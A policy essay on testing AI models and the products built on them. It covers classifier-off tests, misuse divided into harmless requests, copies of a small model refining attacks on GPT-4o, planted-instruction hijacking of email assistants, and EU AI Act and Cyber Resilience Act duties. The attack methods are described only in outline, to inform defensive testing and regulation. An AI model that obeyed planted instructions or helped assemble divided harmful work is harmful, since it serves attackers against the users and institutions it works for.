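A model's name can refer to its bare weights, the weights together with the developer's classifiers, or the public service with its monitoring, account checks and standing instructions. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A test like this shows what the model may do if the classifiers fail or someone gets past them, but not how often customers of the public service would see the same behaviour. The 2026 test can also understate what someone who stole the weights could do, because the model's trained refusals were still in place.

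The opposite mistake is to credit the model with what its filters did. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every one of FAR.AI's requests, so the result is almost no evidence about the model itself. Nobody could have inferred from it how well Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, resists jailbreaks.

An integrator needs results with and without the classifiers. Suppose attackers hijack the bank's assistant in 20 per cent of scenarios with the classifiers off and 0.5 per cent with them on. The bank can rely on the low figure only if its contract includes the classifiers and requires the developer to give notice before changing them. If both figures are close to 0.5 per cent, the model itself resists the attacks, and a classifier failure puts the bank at less risk.

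### Harm divided into harmless pieces

Tests that check one request at a time can miss some misuse. A fraudster who wants a company's customers to pay into the wrong account might ask for a polite letter announcing a change of bank, then for a translation, then for a program that inserts names from a spreadsheet. Office workers make all of these requests every day, so a model that refused them would be useless, and a model that answered them would pass a test that checks each answer separately.

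In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had split harmful work into innocent-looking requests. A developer might recognise such a pattern if the requests come from one account or from accounts it can link, but is much less likely to if the attackers use several companies' models, since each company sees only the requests sent to its own models.

Attackers can also use one model to get more out of another. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a small open-weight model wrote attacks on GPT-4o, shared notes on what had worked and recombined their best attempts over 15 rounds. An automated judge counted 33 per cent of the attacks as successes in the first two rounds and 73 per cent in the last. One of the researchers read the answers and found that 45.8 per cent of all 225 attacks had produced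 usable harmful content. Because that content came from GPT-4o, a test of the small model's knowledge would have missed its role in persistently refining the attacks.

An independent team could test for divided misuse much as it would for distillation, by running a mock campaign that uses many accounts and in which no single request breaks the rules. Only a developer that hosts its model can take this test. To test a campaign that uses several companies' models, the team would need all of those companies to take part, and the result would depend on how quickly they shared warnings.

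### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on its context. For example, the fraudster's letter may be identical to one that a real supplier sends after changing banks. The difference is who owns the new account. The model doesn't have that information, so no amount of training could make it refuse only the fraudulent request. The bank that receives the payment can check the name on the account.

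Riegler and colleagues make a similar argument about capability. They planted nine flaws in a small program and searched for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Used with a full set of conventional security tools, the model helped to find all nine. Without the pattern search and the test inputs that the researchers had written by hand, it pointed to two of the flawed lines and couldn't trigger a crash from any flaw. The researchers conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the software around it and the test procedure combined.

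The experiment supports a narrower claim. Its perfect score mostly shows that a system's result can reveal almost nothing about the model inside it, because the researchers had refined the tools on the same nine flaws and conventional methods did nearly all the work. They also cite a study with better evidence of how much a system can change what a model achieves. In that study, the same model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the software around it.

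Even though safety depends so much on the system, regulators still have a reason to test models, because one model serves thousands of integrators. Tallam and Miller point out that most companies use closed models that they can't retrain. If the developer halves the rate at which its model obeys planted instructions, every product that uses the model benefits from the same update. Some integrators will do a bad job if each has to make up for the weakness with its own software.

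A weakness shared by several models also endangers many products at once. In Gray Swan's competition, for example, one template hijacked nine models. Context matters less for the gravest harms, because reliable instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. These are good reasons to test models, but a model passing a test still isn't evidence that a particular product is secure.

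An integrator also can't learn the full extent of a model's capabilities from the developer's test. Riegler and colleagues call the developer's estimate of capability a lower bound, because it covers only what the developer's own prompts, tools and training budget brought out. Someone with better software may get more from the same model. They accept that this supports restricting access to dangerous models, and describe such restrictions as necessary but not sufficient.

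### Who could owe which test in the EU

EU law divides the work between the companies that build models and those that build products. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what model developers, system providers and deploying organisations know about one another's work.

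Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to protect those systems against attack. Article 53, which covers general-purpose models more widely, requires developers to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. But integrators have no clear right to see the description of adversarial testing. The Act requires that description only for models with systemic risk, and it belongs in the technical file that the AI Office can request.

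Article 25 can move duties from one company to another. Suppose the bank bought its assistant from a software company and then began using it to assess loan applicants. Riegler and colleagues explain that putting a general-purpose system to this high-risk use would make the bank the provider, with a provider's duties. The software company would have to hand over documentation and give the bank access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

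The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer must check the components it builds into a product, including open-source ones, and can't pass responsibility for the finished product entirely to its suppliers. A company that sells email assistants would therefore have to examine the model it uses. The duty doesn't apply to a bank that builds an assistant only for its own staff, because the bank isn't selling a product.

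| Company | What it owes | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Adversarial tests of the model | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Developer of another general-purpose model | Documentation for integrators, but no attack tests | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Protection of the whole system, from December 2027 at the earliest | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use | The same as any provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 |
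| Seller of an email assistant | Checks on the model as a component, and security of the product | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(5) |
| Bank that builds an email assistant for its own staff | No clear duty under these provisions | None of these |

The last row is the weak point, because hijacking becomes dangerous when a model is connected to a mailbox. Data protection and banking rules may require the bank to test its security in general, but the provisions in the table don't clearly require it to test the assistant for planted instructions. Connecting the model doesn't make the bank a model developer either. Adding tools and permissions uses no training computation, and Riegler and colleagues cite Commission guidance under which a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

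They propose that the duty to assess a system should depend on who controls it and what they can foresee, and they leave the question of liability for harm to regulators. For hijacking, this would mean that the developer tests the model in a reference assistant and whoever grants the permissions tests the finished system. A bank with a small technical staff could do its part with the inserted-command test and a limited set of planted emails. It shouldn't have to repeat the developer's large-scale search for new attacks, because it lacks the data and skill to do so.

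### What an integrator needs from the developer

For this division to work, the developer has to disclose more than an attack success rate and the conditions under which testers measured it. The bank also needs to know how far the developer's test system resembled its own:

- whether the version that the bank buys includes the safeguards that the testers left on;
- which tools, permissions and standing instructions the test assistant had;
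- which kinds of product the developer didn't test, for example several agents working together;
- which weaknesses the developer knows about and can't fix;
- how much fine-tuning or changing the standing instructions affects the results;
- when the developer will announce changes to the model or its classifiers, and which tests it will repeat.

The developer should also supply a version of its test that the bank can run on its own assistant. If the developer reports a hijacking rate of 1 per cent and the bank measures 8 per cent with the same attacks, the bank's software is probably making the model easier to hijack. Without a shared test, the bank couldn't tell whether the higher rate came from its product or from more skilled testers.

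Most integrators don't need the text of the attacks, and developers may object that giving working attacks to thousands of companies amounts to publishing them. A developer or a public institute could instead host the test, send the planted emails to a copy of the bank's assistant loaded with invented customer data, and return only the results. The bank would have to connect the copy to the same kinds of tools as the real assistant, including the program that displays its answers, because Copilot's data leaked through that kind of program.
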